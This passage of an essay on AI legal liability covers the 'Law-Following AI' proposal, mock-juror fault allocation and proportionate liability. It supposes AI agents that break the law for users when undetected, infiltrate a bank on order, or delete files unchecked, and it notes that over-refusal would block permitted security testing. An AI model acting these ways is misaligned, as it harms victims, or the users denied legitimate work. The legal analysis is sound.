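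Participants also held the manufacturer and the other parties involved responsible, and thought they deserved punishment too. Lima and colleagues conclude that dividing liability among everyone involved would match public opinion, and suggest joint and several liability as a starting point. They also ask whether punishing a manufacturer would reduce people's wish to punish its machine. If so, holding companies liable might satisfy that wish as well as compensate victims.

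### Giving machines a legal duty to refuse

A machine that cannot pay or suffer might still be able to follow the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents and, at least where the stakes are high, require companies to design agents that obey them. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse illegal orders. An "AI henchman", by contrast, would break the law for its user whenever it expected to get away with it. Making the user liable would deter a henchman only from offences that someone is likely to detect.

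O'Keefe and colleagues do not want AI agents to become legal persons. A legal person has both rights and duties, but the law can separate the two. Young children, for example, have rights but few duties. Under their proposal, an AI agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily any rights. They imagine a knife that could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so, and that an agent that can read and apply the law is in a similar position.

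Many offences also require intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether a machine can have either. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could infer them from the agent's instructions, training and written reasoning. If Henry tells the agent to infiltrate a bank and it writes out a plan, a court could conclude from the order and the plan that the agent was trying to break in, without needing a theory of machine consciousness. Alternatively, lawmakers could write offences for AI that depend only on what the agent did.

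The proposal leaves open which laws an agent must follow, though criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law come first. It also leaves open how certain the agent must be that an action is illegal before it refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. Some tolerance seems necessary, because an agent that refused whenever it had doubts would refuse to test a bank's security even when the bank asked it to.

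### Clearer liability or a new scapegoat

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that giving machines legal duties would make human responsibility clearer. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong. An AI agent with no duties cannot commit a tort, so the company behind it cannot be held vicariously liable. A person could also escape a duty by giving a job to an agent instead of an employee. Under their proposal, developers and users would have to ensure that their agents follow the law. If an agent robbed a bank on request, the bank could then point to a specific obligation that the vendor had failed to meet.

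The argument is strongest for governments. Legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to deter unlawful orders. Human staff may refuse such orders, but a government that replaced them with AI henchmen would lose that safeguard. Requiring government agents to be able to refuse would prevent some of the harm before anyone had to sue.

Critics such as Daniel Leufer object that treating AI as an agent hides the people behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that it more accurately describes those people as creating and directing a new kind of actor, and so helps identify their responsibilities. The reply is reasonable as legal theory, but it assumes that judges and jurors will look past the machine to the company, and the mock jurors often did not.

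If the law gave the AI a duty to check before deleting files, more jurors might reason like the one who put 65% of the fault on it and no separate blame on the deployer. Under proportionate liability, a court that left the AI's share in place would assign $65,000 of a $100,000 loss to a party with no money. A company could encourage jurors to blame the AI by arguing that its agent broke the law on its own.

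The danger arises mainly when people divide a fixed sum between the AI and the company, since separate ratings give little sign that people who blame the AI more blame the company less. In Lima and colleagues' survey, people who wanted to punish the machine could also punish its manufacturer. A legal duty for machines is therefore unlikely to stop the public from blaming the company, but it could cost victims money unless the law also specifies who pays when a machine breaks its duty.

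In the bank case, the vendor could have to pay the agent's share. The court would find that the agent should have refused Henry's order and add the agent's 23% of the fault to the vendor's 36%, leaving Henry's share at 41%. If the law gave the agent a duty to refuse but made no one pay its share, the bank would lose $23,000 of every $100,000 stolen, even if Henry and the vendor both paid their own shares in full.
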